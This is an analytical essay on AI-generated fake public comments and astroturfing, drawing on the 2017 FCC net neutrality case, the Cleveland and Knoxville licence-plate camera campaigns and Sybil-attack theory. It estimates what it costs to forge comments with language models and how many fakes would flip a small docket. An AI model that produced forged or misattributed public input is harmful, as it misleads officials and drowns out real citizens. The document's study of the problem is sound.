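# Fake public participation by AI and the public's ability to steer AI policy

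## How the public's wishes about AI reach the people who decide

Public participation in artificial intelligence (AI) policy means people outside government telling officials what they want done about AI. They answer opinion polls, write to regulators about proposed rules, sign petitions and join campaigns, and officials can draw on these views when they decide how companies may build and sell AI systems. AI systems can now write a letter to a regulator or fill in a survey for almost nothing, in the name of someone who does not exist or never agreed to it. AI might therefore weaken the public's influence over AI policy. How much influence the public could lose depends on how much it had before AI could fake participation, and the record, most of it American, suggests that it did not have very much.

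### The steering loop

Public influence on policy works as a loop with four steps. People form a view, such as that a bank should not let software alone refuse a loan. A feedback channel, which is any route by which people's wishes reach policymakers, carries the view to an official. The official weighs it against the statute, the technical evidence, the budget, and the wishes of the president or minister. Policy then changes or stays the same, people see the result, and some of them change their minds or write again.

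The loop can fail at any step. People who know little about AI may have no settled view to send. A channel may carry the views of only the few people who follow government for a living. An official may read everything and act on none of it, or may act without saying so, and the writers will then reasonably conclude that they wasted their time. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites a study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which an average of only 32% of citizens thought it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

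The public also makes its wishes known to decision-makers through elections, lawsuits and protest. But comment periods, opinion polls and advocacy are the channels most open to invented people, and they do not all measure the same thing.

### What each channel measures

A comment period is a fixed time in which anyone may send a public body their views on a proposed rule or permit. American federal agencies publish about 3,700 proposed rules a year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The period usually lasts 30 to 60 days, though the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) notes that a complex rule may get 180 days or more. The agency receives arguments and facts from people who heard about the proposal and cared enough to write. It can learn from them that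 a definition is unworkable or that the drafters forgot about some kind of business, but not what share of the country agrees, because nobody knows how the people who wrote differ from those who didn't.

There are few checks on who submits comments on proposed federal rules. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs federal rulemaking, does not require commenters to give their names or agencies to verify them. Federal Times (2019), reporting on GAO's findings, said the website will accept a comment even if the commenter types a single letter into each required field or makes up an address. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies. Between 5% and 30% of them, depending on the agency, said they had not made the comment. At eight of the agencies, most comments had no email address, so GAO could not check them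 this way.

Regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments, has software that tests whether a commenter is human. The Administrative Conference of the United States, in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), correctly distinguishes this from proof of identity, since a person can pass the test under any name. The site has also stopped letting outside software submit comments automatically for a campaign's supporters. Frontanes (2026), in *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available*, told organisations using the campaign product EveryAction that supporters would now have to copy and paste the prepared text themselves.

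In an opinion poll, the pollster chooses the question and, in more careful polls, the people who answer it. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list covering the population, such as a file of postal addresses, so nobody can volunteer. Each person has a known chance of selection, so a statistician can work out how far the result is likely to differ from the true figure. If 1,000 people drawn at random split evenly on a question, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points. The usual margin of error is roughly double that, or three points either way. Refusals make the calculation somewhat less reliable, since people who decline may think differently from people who answer.

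An opt-in poll is a survey of people who volunteered to answer, usually online and often for a small reward. It is faster and much cheaper than a probability sample. The pollster weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population in age, sex, education and other traits, but weighting cannot fully correct for whatever made these people volunteer, and the formula for random draws does not strictly apply. Somebody who wants to distort an opt-in poll can also sign up for it, several times if the company's checks are weak, without waiting for the invitation that a probability sample requires.

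Either kind of poll reaches people who would never write to a regulator, but it is less good at finding out the reasons for their views, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 poll of 24,000 people in 21 countries by the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto. When asked who should regulate AI, people preferred the companies that develop it, but only 21% said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. An official could cite either finding as the will of the public.

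Advocacy includes letters to legislators, petitions and organised campaigns. It reflects how much some people care and how well somebody has organised them, but it does not sample the public, and it often has no deadline. A petition signature may be no more than a name and an email address. Advocacy also reaches comment periods through mass comment campaigns, in which many real people send the same or similar comments at an organiser's prompting. A person who pastes in a charity's text has still chosen to send it, so identical wording does not make a comment fake. It does make the totals hard to interpret, as do differences in how agencies post the comments. In 2019 GAO found that some agencies posted every copy while others posted a single example with a count, and that practice varied even within one agency.

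### What American law asks of officials

The Administrative Procedure Act lets the public submit "data, views, or arguments" on a proposed rule. The agency must consider the "relevant matter presented" and publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts have added a duty to reply, so if someone challenges the rule, the agency must show that it considered and answered every comment that raised a significant issue.

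Agencies do not have to count the comments for and against a proposed rule. The Office of the Federal Register tells commenters that the process is "not like a ballot initiative", and that an agency may not base its final rule on how many more comments support it than oppose it. One comment that exposes an error in the agency's cost estimate can therefore matter more than a hundred thousand that only state support or opposition. The Administrative Conference of the United States, however, took no position in 2021 on whether agencies should consider the numbers at all.

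Officials seem to give a little weight to the number of comments. GAO surveyed 52 program offices at ten agencies, and RegReport's *GAO report* (2020) highlighted the answers from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where only one office responded. That office rated the substance of a comment "extremely important", the number of comments on a particular issue "moderately important", and the totals for and against the rule "slightly important". GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020) reported that almost all the offices surveyed said comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their final rules. The offices were describing their own work, and "at least some" could mean very few changes, but the result is some evidence that officials read the comments.

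The duty to answer also takes a lot of work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that changing one number in the American air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, a 200-page preamble and the processing of 700,000 comments. Agencies have begun to use AI for some of the reading. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Such tools may well help staff find their way around a large docket (the public file of a proceeding), but an agency is not allowed to base its decision on a tally of supporters and opponents.

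These duties apply when an agency makes a rule, but not when it gathers views for a report or issues a policy statement explaining how it interprets an existing law. A fair amount of AI policy has taken the form of such reports or statements.

### Three governments ask about AI

The Australian government often starts a consultation by publishing a discussion paper, which sets out a problem and some possible responses, and inviting the public to reply. American agencies usually ask for comments on a rule they have already drafted. The Australian method involves people earlier, when more is undecided, but gives them less specific text to criticise.

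Aaronson and Moreno compared three government consultations on AI, one each from Australia, the United States and Colombia. They listed everyone whose response was public, sorted the respondents by how they described themselves, and looked for evidence that each government had sought out a broad public and used the responses. They chose countries that publish the comments they receive. Some governments, including Canada's, do not, so the three cases may make consultations in general look better than they are.

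| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models with downloadable weights | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of those published | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% |

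That is about one in 50,000 Australians, one in 700,000 Colombians and one in a million Americans. A few dozen good letters can be enough if the aim is to collect expert arguments, but such low numbers matter a great deal if a government means to say afterwards that it has heard from the public.

The reasons for the low turnout were mundane. The American agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, announced its call in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which few members of the public read. The call asked nine major questions with 52 sub-questions. Of the 241 individuals who replied, 81 did so anonymously. Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but left it out of the call for comments, and one respondent complained of not being able to find it.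 Australia's industry department tried hardest, holding a virtual town hall with 345 participants and eleven roundtables with about 200 more. Its consultation also overlapped with the report of a royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to take part.

The governments differed most in what they did with the replies. The American agency was preparing a report for the White House, so the legal duty to answer comments did not apply. The report mentioned that the agency had asked for comments but did not show how they had affected it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The draft's structure and content were intact, and no changes were marked as coming from the public. When Aaronson and Moreno wrote to ask, the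 ministry replied that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated the relevant ones. This may have been true, but outsiders could not check it. Australia published an interim response that matched public concerns to planned measures, cited individual submissions, and promised a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards, which the government then set up.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged their publics, but that none was responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, where readers can trace at least one decision to the submissions. For the United States and Colombia, the evidence shows only that neither government documented any public influence, not that there was none, though citizens deciding whether to take part again would have trouble telling the difference.

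### Two proceedings in 2026

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, invited public comment on a proposed policy statement about AI. The FTC (2026) proposed that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, and that federal law might override conflicting state laws. Agencies are not legally required to seek comments on a policy statement. The law firm BCLP (2026) called the invitation a "curious step", although the think tank TechFreedom (2026) had urged the FTC in March to seek comments. The public had 24 days to comment after the proposal was published in the Federal Register. The docket for the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026) showed 40 comments in late July, shortly before the deadline.

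More comments arrived at the end, some from professional policy organisations. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a long constitutional argument for withdrawing the statement on the last day. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, also wanted it dropped, while the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the attention to state laws and urged the agency to be restrained about its own powers. It is doubtful that any of them could change much, since a presidential order had directed the FTC to issue such a statement. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) predicted that the agency would mostly ignore the comments but held that they "still matter for the record", presumably because a later court case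 could draw on them.

Colorado offers a more encouraging example, at least for those with staff to write in. Its Department of Law took comments in September 2026 on rules for automated decisions and chatbots, and issued a revised draft on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, acknowledged "a number of constructive revisions" in response to the September round. Businesses had also asked for more time to comply, but the department kept the starting date of 1 January 2027 and said only that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Still, the Chamber, a federation that represents the interests of more than three million businesses, saw the department respond in about a month.

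## What counts as fake participation

Fake participation is input presented as the view of one or more people who do not exist, did not consent, or do not hold that view. The US Chamber of Commerce has staff to write its letters, and its members stood to gain from the changes it asked Colorado to make. Its letter was still genuine participation, because the Chamber signed it and officials knew whose interests it represented.

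Five questions are enough to classify most cases: whether the person exists, whether they agreed to take part, whether they hold the view expressed, whether they are counted only once, and whether the official knows who organised the effort. Participation is fake if the answer to any of the first four is no. A hidden organiser is a different fault, since a company can secretly recruit people who are real, willing and sincere.

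A fake comment can use a real person's name without consent or the name of someone who doesn't exist. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received both kinds in 2017, when it took comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. According to the Federalist Society's summary of a later investigation by New York's attorney general, marketing firms had falsified more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, using the names of real people who had not consented. The firms had collected or bought the names earlier. There were also more than 9.3 million fake comments against repeal, most of them submitted by a 19-year-old student using software that made up the names. Nobody could complain that those invented names had been misused. An email survey like GAO's can detect a stolen name if its owner replies, but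 an invented person with a dead address looks much like a real one who didn't reply.

Belief is harder to check, because a real person can willingly send a view they don't hold. *Serf and Turf* (2011) described a paid form of this, which it called crowdturfing. A customer takes a campaign to an agent, who splits it into small tasks, such as posting praise for a new restaurant. The agent then pays workers who send back a link or screenshot as proof. The workers are real and have agreed to the job, but they don't need to have eaten at the restaurant.

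### Who wrote the words

None of the five questions is about who wrote the text. Forgers can write fake comments without AI. A person who reads a chatbot's draft and sends it, however, has adopted its words, just like a supporter who pastes in a charity's template. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that AI tools could summarise a proposed rule and compose comments for people who lack the time or confidence to write their own.

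*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report by consultants to the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, similarly separates authorship from identity. It describes three categories of comments. Mass comments arrive in far larger numbers than an agency usually receives, often through a mass comment campaign. Fraudulent comments, which the consultants preferred to call "malattributed", carry the name of someone who did not submit them. Computer-generated comments are written by software. A single comment can belong to all three categories, but only false attribution makes it fake. The report predates ChatGPT, and its categories have no obvious place for the now common case of a person who asks a chatbot for a draft, changes a sentence and submits it.

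ProMarket (2021) criticized the Conference's preliminary report, saying that it and the attorney general's report "could not be further apart in terms of perspective", since the attorney general had described special interests hiring companies to produce fraud. The advocacy group Free Press was more worried about the real people in mass campaigns. It welcomed the Conference's attempt to separate real comments from fake ones, but feared that the proposal might still disparage mass comments as disruptive. Both concerns are fair and support keeping the categories separate. If an agency treats repetition as a sign of fraud, it will reject comments from real supporters and miss forged comments with varied wording.

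### Astroturfing, lobbying and disinformation

Astroturfing is an organised campaign disguised as spontaneous support from ordinary people. The word goes back to 1985, when Senator Lloyd Bentsen, who wanted to raise taxes on alcohol, received many letters opposing this and supposedly remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inauthentic Authenticity* that the story leaves open who produced the letters. The alcohol lobby may have written and sent them itself, paid others to do it, or drafted letters that citizens then signed and sent. If citizens signed letters they agreed with, the letters were astroturf but not fake participation.

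Alloing and colleagues reviewed the research on astroturfing and found no settled definition. They propose asking whether a campaign's public is authentic and whether its sponsor is open about its role. Friends of Glass presented itself as a movement of European citizens who like glass bottles. It had real supporters, but a public relations agency ran it for the bottle manufacturers. Amazon's campaign against unionisation had a known sponsor but relied on tweets of doubtful origin, supposedly from its employees. The two questions work well for classifying campaigns, but an official with a single letter also needs to know about consent and double counting, so the longer list is more useful here.

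Some definitions of astroturfing are wider. The Brennan Center describes it as recruiting individuals to send letters, often prewritten, that give a false appearance of grassroots feeling. Unless "false" is read strictly, this covers many ordinary mass comment campaigns, in which a charity organises the letters openly and puts its name at the top of the template.

Lobbyists, unlike astroturfers, say who their client is. Disinformation concerns whether a message is true, regardless of who sends it. Alloing and colleagues observe that a politician who lies under their own name is spreading disinformation but not astroturfing. An organisation that poses as a private individual is astroturfing even if what it posts is true and therefore not disinformation.

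### One party posing as many

Computer scientists call the counting problem a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many in a system that counts each participant once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed in 2002 that a system dealing with strangers at a distance cannot prevent this without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

Suppose a system has no such authority and instead makes each newcomer prove they are a separate participant by performing a task, such as solving a puzzle. The task must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can do it ρ times and present ρ identities (rounded down to a whole number). This limit holds only if everyone does the task at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can reuse the same resources to do it as often as they like. Letting accepted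 members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker with enough false members can have them vouch for any number of others.

Douceur was writing about computer networks, but comment websites are also vulnerable to one person posing as many. Their users are strangers, any test must be easy enough for an elderly person with an old phone to pass, and a website can't test everyone at once during a 60-day comment period. A town hall meeting is much safer because people attend in person, so nobody can pose as several attendees at once.

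How much an attacker gains depends on how officials use the input. A poll counts every respondent, so each false identity moves the result. In American rulemaking, totals carry little weight, so repeating a bad argument under forty names adds little to its influence.

### The Cleveland texts

In spring 2026, residents of Cleveland, Ohio, received text messages about the city's 100 licence plate readers, cameras that photograph every passing vehicle and store the images in a database. The city's contract with the manufacturer, Flock Safety, was due to expire at the end of June. Signal Cleveland, a local news outlet, saw texts whose sender gave the name "Sam with NDC". One linked to an online poll with the logo of the National Diversity Coalition, a Los Angeles nonprofit. The coalition's staff said no Sam worked there and that they would take legal action against whoever was using its identity.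 One text also gave a date for a council vote on legislation that nobody had introduced yet.

Anyone who clicked "support" reached a page asking how crime had affected them and why they believed the city should back such tools. Software turned their answers into an email they could send to their council member. Council member Kris Harsh tried it and typed "Crime hurts us all". The AI-written email added that cameras could help find the people responsible and "maybe even get stolen stuff back". Harsh warned colleagues about apparent astroturfing and said every member had received about 20 of these emails. Clues on the web pages seemed to lead to a California lobbyist, who did not respond to the outlet. When asked whether Flock was involved, its spokesperson said only that the company supported residents sharing their opinions.

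Nothing in this account suggests that the senders were invented. They had clicked "support" and could choose whether to send the email, so the messages meet the tests of existence and consent, and probably belief. The organiser failed badly on disclosure by using another group's name. This was astroturfing with apparently real supporters, and a council member who deleted all 20 emails would probably have ignored the views of some constituents.

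A similar campaign in Knoxville, Tennessee, shows how real supporters can still give a misleading picture. Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, reports that a nonprofit called Neighbors for Strong Communities, in partnership with Flock, texted residents in July and offered AI help with writing to officials. Ashley Smith, a resident, noticed that the site would supply text only if she supported the cameras. Such help makes it easier to write in support than in opposition, so the letters overstate support. The Contrarian relays a more serious allegation from another resident, that the site sent messages directly to the county commission under participants' names. If participants had not approved those messages, the messages also fail on consent. The nonprofit says that it designed and managed the campaign independently and helped residents share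 their own experiences.

Neither campaign was a clear success. Knox County's commissioners voted in August to cancel the Flock contract. Cleveland extended its contract in July, but only for six months and with six council members opposed (Richmond, 2026, *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails*). By December the council was expected to vote on a deal with a competitor, Axon (Lewis, 2026, *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails*).

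### Cases on which people disagree

| Case | Exists? | Consented? | Holds the view? | Counted once? | Organiser disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident approves a letter AI wrote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No organiser |
| Cleveland email | Apparently | Yes, if the resident sent it | Probably | Apparently | No |
| Personal AI agent comments for its owner | Yes | Depends on the instruction | Depends on the instruction | Yes, if it comments once | No organiser |
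| Paid supporter who agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the payment is public |
| Foreign account with a false identity posts true facts | No | Nobody to ask | Nobody to hold it | No, if one operator runs several | No |

The resident's letter is genuine, but some of its claims may be false. Harsh typed four words, and the software added several claims. These additions hardly matter to a council member who wants to know how many constituents like the cameras, but they matter more to a regulator, who reads comments for reasons and facts. If the software makes up a burglary and the resident doesn't notice, the letter gives the regulator false evidence, even though the resident's support is real.

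A personal AI agent is a program that acts for its owner with some independence. An owner who tells it to oppose a particular rule has expressed a view and left the writing to the agent. But an owner who tells it to comment on anything that might affect their business may never have heard of the rule. The agent can only predict what that owner would think, so the comment fails on belief unless the owner sees and approves it. This differs from a trade association commenting on matters its members have not read about, because the association signs its own name, while the agent's comment is presented as the owner's personal view. The law on such comments is unsettled. The Administrative Procedure Act gives "interested persons" the chance to comment, and consultants to the Administrative Conference of the United States warned that computer-generated comments might raise legal issues under that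 phrase.

Alloing and colleagues class people who are paid to take part as an inauthentic public. This seems too strict when the paid supporters already agree with the cause, since lobbyists are also paid to argue for what they may well believe. But when people are paid to comment, an official can no longer infer that they cared enough to write unprompted. Disclosing the payment solves most of this problem. Volunteers can also be hard to classify. *Trend Alert* (2021) studied centrally planned campaigns during an Indian general election, in which a political organisation gathered supporters and asked them to post on Twitter. It found little doubt that their support was genuine, but suggested that such campaigns might drown out more substantive participation by citizens.

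The foreign account is fake whatever it posts, because the person it claims to be does not exist. An official can still check its facts and use them, since a figure for a power station's emissions can be correct whoever sends it. But the official should not count the account as a local resident who opposes the power station. Defenders of anonymous speech may object that a whistleblower needs a false name too. Withholding a name is different from claiming to be a mother of three from Ohio, though a frightened employee might have good reason to make such a false claim.

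### What AI changes

AI has made it easier to fake each additional voice that sounds distinct and plausible. People were forging letters long before AI, and the student with the name generator showed in 2017 that faking participation in bulk was already easy.

Fake comments used to be hard to vary. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) reports that only about 6% of the comments in the FCC proceeding were unique, and that on nine occasions more than 75,000 entered the docket in the same second. According to the Brennan Center, similar wording exposed the fake comments. A language model can give each invented person their own job, grievance and spelling mistakes, and *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) warned that one actor's messages could then look like the opinions of many people.

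AI can also keep up a persona. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes bots, trained to sound like political candidates, that hold personalised text conversations with thousands of potential voters at once. A suspicious official could once write back to a constituent and see whether anyone sensible answered. An AI-enabled actor (any company, state, campaign, individual or AI system that uses AI to produce or manage participation) could use the same ability as these bots to answer the official's follow-up questions in character.

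The cost of the writing is easy to estimate. The following calculation is an illustration, with assumed lengths. OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text averaging roughly three quarters of an English word, with separate rates for what the model reads and what it writes. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*, checked in October 2026, lists the small model GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Suppose that each comment needs 2,000 tokens of instructions, covering the proposed rule and the invented commenter, and runs to 500 tokens, or about 375 words. The cost per comment is then

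(2,000 / 1,000,000 × $0.10) + (500 / 1,000,000 × $0.50) = $0.00045.

Ten thousand different comments would cost $4.50, and a million would cost $450. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) gives the July price of the older GPT-5.6 Luna as $0.20 and $1.20, at which a million would have cost $1,000. Paying people $10 an hour to write a million comments, at 15 minutes each, would cost $2.5 million. A model that reasons at length before writing uses more output tokens, but even ten times as many would raise the cost of a million only from $450 to $2,700.

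These sums cover only the text. A forger may also need names that match real addresses, working email accounts or phone numbers, and a way past the test for human users, which could easily cost more than the writing. These extra costs matter most when a forger wants to send a huge number of messages. A local campaign needs far fewer. At the GPT-6 Luna price, the text of the 20 or so emails that each Cleveland council member received would cost less than one cent.

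## The argument that fake participation could cost the public its say over AI

Cheap fake comments matter to AI policy only if they change how officials treat what the public tells them. The argument that they could, and that the public might lose some of its say over AI for good, has six premises:

1. Public control of AI policy depends partly on feedback channels.
2. These channels rarely check who is speaking.
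3. AI makes fake participation cheap, varied and hard to spot.
4. Officials therefore either act on the fakes or stop heeding the channel.
5. The public's other routes to policymakers do not make up the loss.
6. The loss is hard to reverse, because repairing a channel is itself a policy decision, and the public's wishes about it pass through the same channels.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about officials. Simple arithmetic shows why the public loses influence whether or not officials believe the fake participation is real.

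### What fakes do to a tally

Suppose that N real people comment on a proposed AI rule and that a share s of them are in favour. Somebody then adds M fake comments, all in favour. An official who counts the comments will see this share in favour:

(sN + M) / (N + M)

Suppose 1,000 real people comment on a rule, with 30% supporting it and the rest opposing it. If 400 fake comments in support are added, 700 of the 1,400 comments, or 50%, support the rule. With 1,000 fake comments, support rises to 1,300 of 2,000, or 65%. An official reading the comments then sees nearly two-to-one support for a rule that real commenters oppose by more than two to one.

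When the share of real comments in favour, s, is below half, a forger needs (1 − 2s)N fakes to produce a tie in a docket with N real comments, so small dockets are the easiest to flip. A thousand real comments is a high estimate for an AI docket. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 American federal dockets on AI for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, an average of about 340 each. With 340 real comments and the same 30% in favour, 136 fakes would produce a tie, and generating their text would cost about six cents at the GPT-6 Luna price.

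A warier official knows that some comments may be fake but not how many. Econometricians face a version of this problem, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) traces to a 1995 paper by Horowitz and Manski on what can be learned from contaminated data. How much the official can learn from a tally depends on how many comments could be fake. Suppose there are 1,400 comments, evenly split, and the fakes could be on either side. If at most 10% are fake, real support lies between 44% and 56%. If as many as 400 are fake, it lies between 30% and 70%. If half could be fake, real support could be anything from zero to 100%, and the official has learned nothing from the count. Knowing that only supporters had cheated would help a little, since real support could then be no higher than the 50% in the tally.

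A careful official in this position ignores the tally. The 700 real opponents then lose whatever influence their numbers gave them, even though the forger has deceived nobody.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the political scientist Henry Farrell gave an early warning of this in *‘Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns Are Coming* (2021). They worried about fake support for unpopular positions, but they also warned that public commentary would be "completely discredited". They pointed out that this would ruin even the astroturfing firms, whose business is impersonating the public. It would help lobbyists who can prove who they are, because an official who had given up on public comments would presumably still read a letter from the Chamber of Commerce.

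Something similar seems to have happened to job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for one-off coding jobs. Before language models became common, a well-tailored application (one standard deviation above the average) improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Afterwards, employers put far less value on tailoring. The paper also simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, even though they knew the applications were uninformative.

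An official could instead keep counting but require a larger majority. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) shows the drawback with an example of five voters, two of them fake. Under simple majority rule, the two fakes and one real voter can impose a change that the other two real voters oppose. If a change needs more than 90% of the votes, the fakes can no longer do this, but they can block a change that all three real voters want. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) cites a result that voting rules can both protect real voters from unwanted change and guarantee their power to make changes only if fakes are no more than a third of the electorate. An official who waits for overwhelming support in a comment period will also favour people who want things to stay as they are, even though a comment period is not an election.

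When both sides cheat, real opinion can have almost no effect on the tally. If 60,000 fake comments in favour and 40,000 against are added to the 1,000 real ones, the tally shows 59.7% support. With real support at 70% instead of 30%, it would show 60.1%. The tally then measures how much money, or at least effort, each side put into faking comments. In the net neutrality proceeding, internet providers paid consultants $8.2 million to generate comments, and the student with the name generator submitted about as many.

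A company that submits fake comments may want officials to stop listening to the public, rather than to make its own side look more popular. *Troll Farms* (Denter and Ginzburg, 2024) models a government supporter who can replace any of the genuine messages that voters receive with fakes, at no cost. Voters know that there are fakes but cannot tell which messages they are. The supporter still leaves some genuine messages in place, because voters would learn nothing from messages that were all fake and would ignore them. A company that only wants officials to ignore the public has no reason for this restraint, and might be happy for everyone to know that the docket was full of fakes.

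### Objections to the premises

The best objection to the claim that public control depends on consultations comes from critics who say existing ones give the public little influence. Caputo argues that American comment periods fail as "a true form of democratic input" because they are dominated by repeat players, who have the resources to engage with technical detail. The three consultations that Aaronson and Moreno compared also support this objection. If the public's influence is already weak, it has less to lose from fake participation, but it can still lose some.

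In a statement attached to the Administrative Conference's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the law professor Richard Pierce raised the main objection to worrying about unchecked identities. He said that rulemaking is not a plebiscite and that useful comments are "rich in data and analysis", which an agency can check no matter who sends them. Nina Mendelson, another law professor, replied in the same document that identity can still matter. For example, an agency writing a rule on disability access should know that a commenter uses a wheelchair.

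Weeks after ChatGPT's release, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (2023) argued that existing safeguards would prevent AI-written comments from overwhelming the system. A later objection is that the effort of writing was never what kept people from participating. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that an AI writing tool on Change.org led to neither more participation nor more successful petitions. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary people will flood every docket, but a weaker reason to doubt that forgers will, since a petition needs real people to sign it and a forger can invent them.

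The claim about officials faces the most organised opposition. The Administrative Conference's consultants, Balla and colleagues, concluded in 2022 that mass, misattributed and computer-generated comments "do not represent a crisis for the regulatory state at this time". One of them, Michael Herz, asked in *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (2021) what mass comments add if agencies read comments rather than count them. If agencies never count comments, fakes cannot mislead them about the numbers, and real people lose nothing when an agency disregards the total.

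Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replied in ProMarket that the audience for comments includes, besides career staff, political appointees and members of Congress, who generally do care how popular a proposal is. Feld says the internet providers paid for fake comments to give the FCC "cover". Mendelson thinks a large volume of comments can be a "yellow flag" that prompts an agency to find out why people are upset. Pierce's point also applies only to rulemaking, not to polls, and legislators who want to be re-elected have good reason to count letters.

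Fakes might also slow down officials who neither believe them nor ignore the channel. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains that agencies use software to group comments with similar wording, so that staff can answer each significant point once. AI comments with varied wording make this harder, and an opponent of a rule could send them just to delay it. The premise should allow for this third outcome, because a public that wants a rule on AI soon is worse off if the rule arrives two years late.

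The best objection to the last two premises comes from Schneier himself. In *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) say that people and governments have "substantial capability to fight back" against the power of AI companies, through antitrust law, human rights protections and publicly owned alternatives. None of these depends on a comment docket free of fakes. The political scientist David Altman is more pessimistic about another route, the citizens' initiative, in which voters propose a law and put it on the ballot. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI can draft the law, find likely signers and invent enthusiastic supporters online, and that this helps the interest groups best placed "to simulate the people". But an initiative is harder to fake than a docket, because invented supporters cannot vote.

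*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) offers a parallel to the claim that the loss would be hard to reverse. It describes a self-reinforcing cycle in automated government welfare decisions, in which people facing an opaque system become resigned and stop applying the pressure that could fix it. But it also expects their disillusionment to end in widespread demands to abolish the system, and people who demand abolition have not given up. Repairs do not always need public pressure either. The managers of Regulations.gov changed how campaigns can submit comments without a popular movement asking them to.

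### What would defeat each premise

The objections turn on facts, and for each premise it is possible to name a finding that would defeat it.

| Premise | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Control depends partly on feedback channels | Governments make the same AI policy whether or not they hear from the public |
| Channels rarely check who is speaking | The main channels already confirm that each participant is real, distinct and willing |
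| AI makes fakes cheap, varied and hard to spot | Names, accounts and human tests cost forgers enough to keep fakes rare, or officials can reliably pick them out |
| Officials act on fakes or stop heeding the channel | Officials who learn of fakes disregard them and give real input the same weight as before |
| Other routes do not make up the loss | Where a channel fails, elections, courts or protest bring AI policy just as close to what the public wants |
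| The loss is hard to reverse | Governments that find a corrupted channel usually repair it within a few years, and officials trust it again |

Officials can start discounting public input if they believe that much of it might be fake, even when little of it is. A finding that forgers rarely use AI would therefore weaken the argument less than it seems to, unless officials heard about it and believed it.

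### How far the conclusion reaches

The first four premises show at most that the public loses some influence through some channels, which falls short of losing control. The fifth is needed to show that the public is worse off overall, and the sixth to show that it stays that way. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and thought them independent, would give the first four together a 41% chance and all six a 26% chance. The premises are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the claim that the public loses some influence is clearly easier to defend than the claim that it loses control.

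The public could also lose only part of its say over AI. An official may give comments half the weight they used to get, or distrust an online poll but still believe a survey based on a probability sample. The public might lose most of its say over an obscure rule on automated lending but keep it on data centres, where angry neighbours can turn up in person. Asking only whether the public has "lost control" would be a mistake, because its influence could shrink substantially long before anyone would describe it that way.

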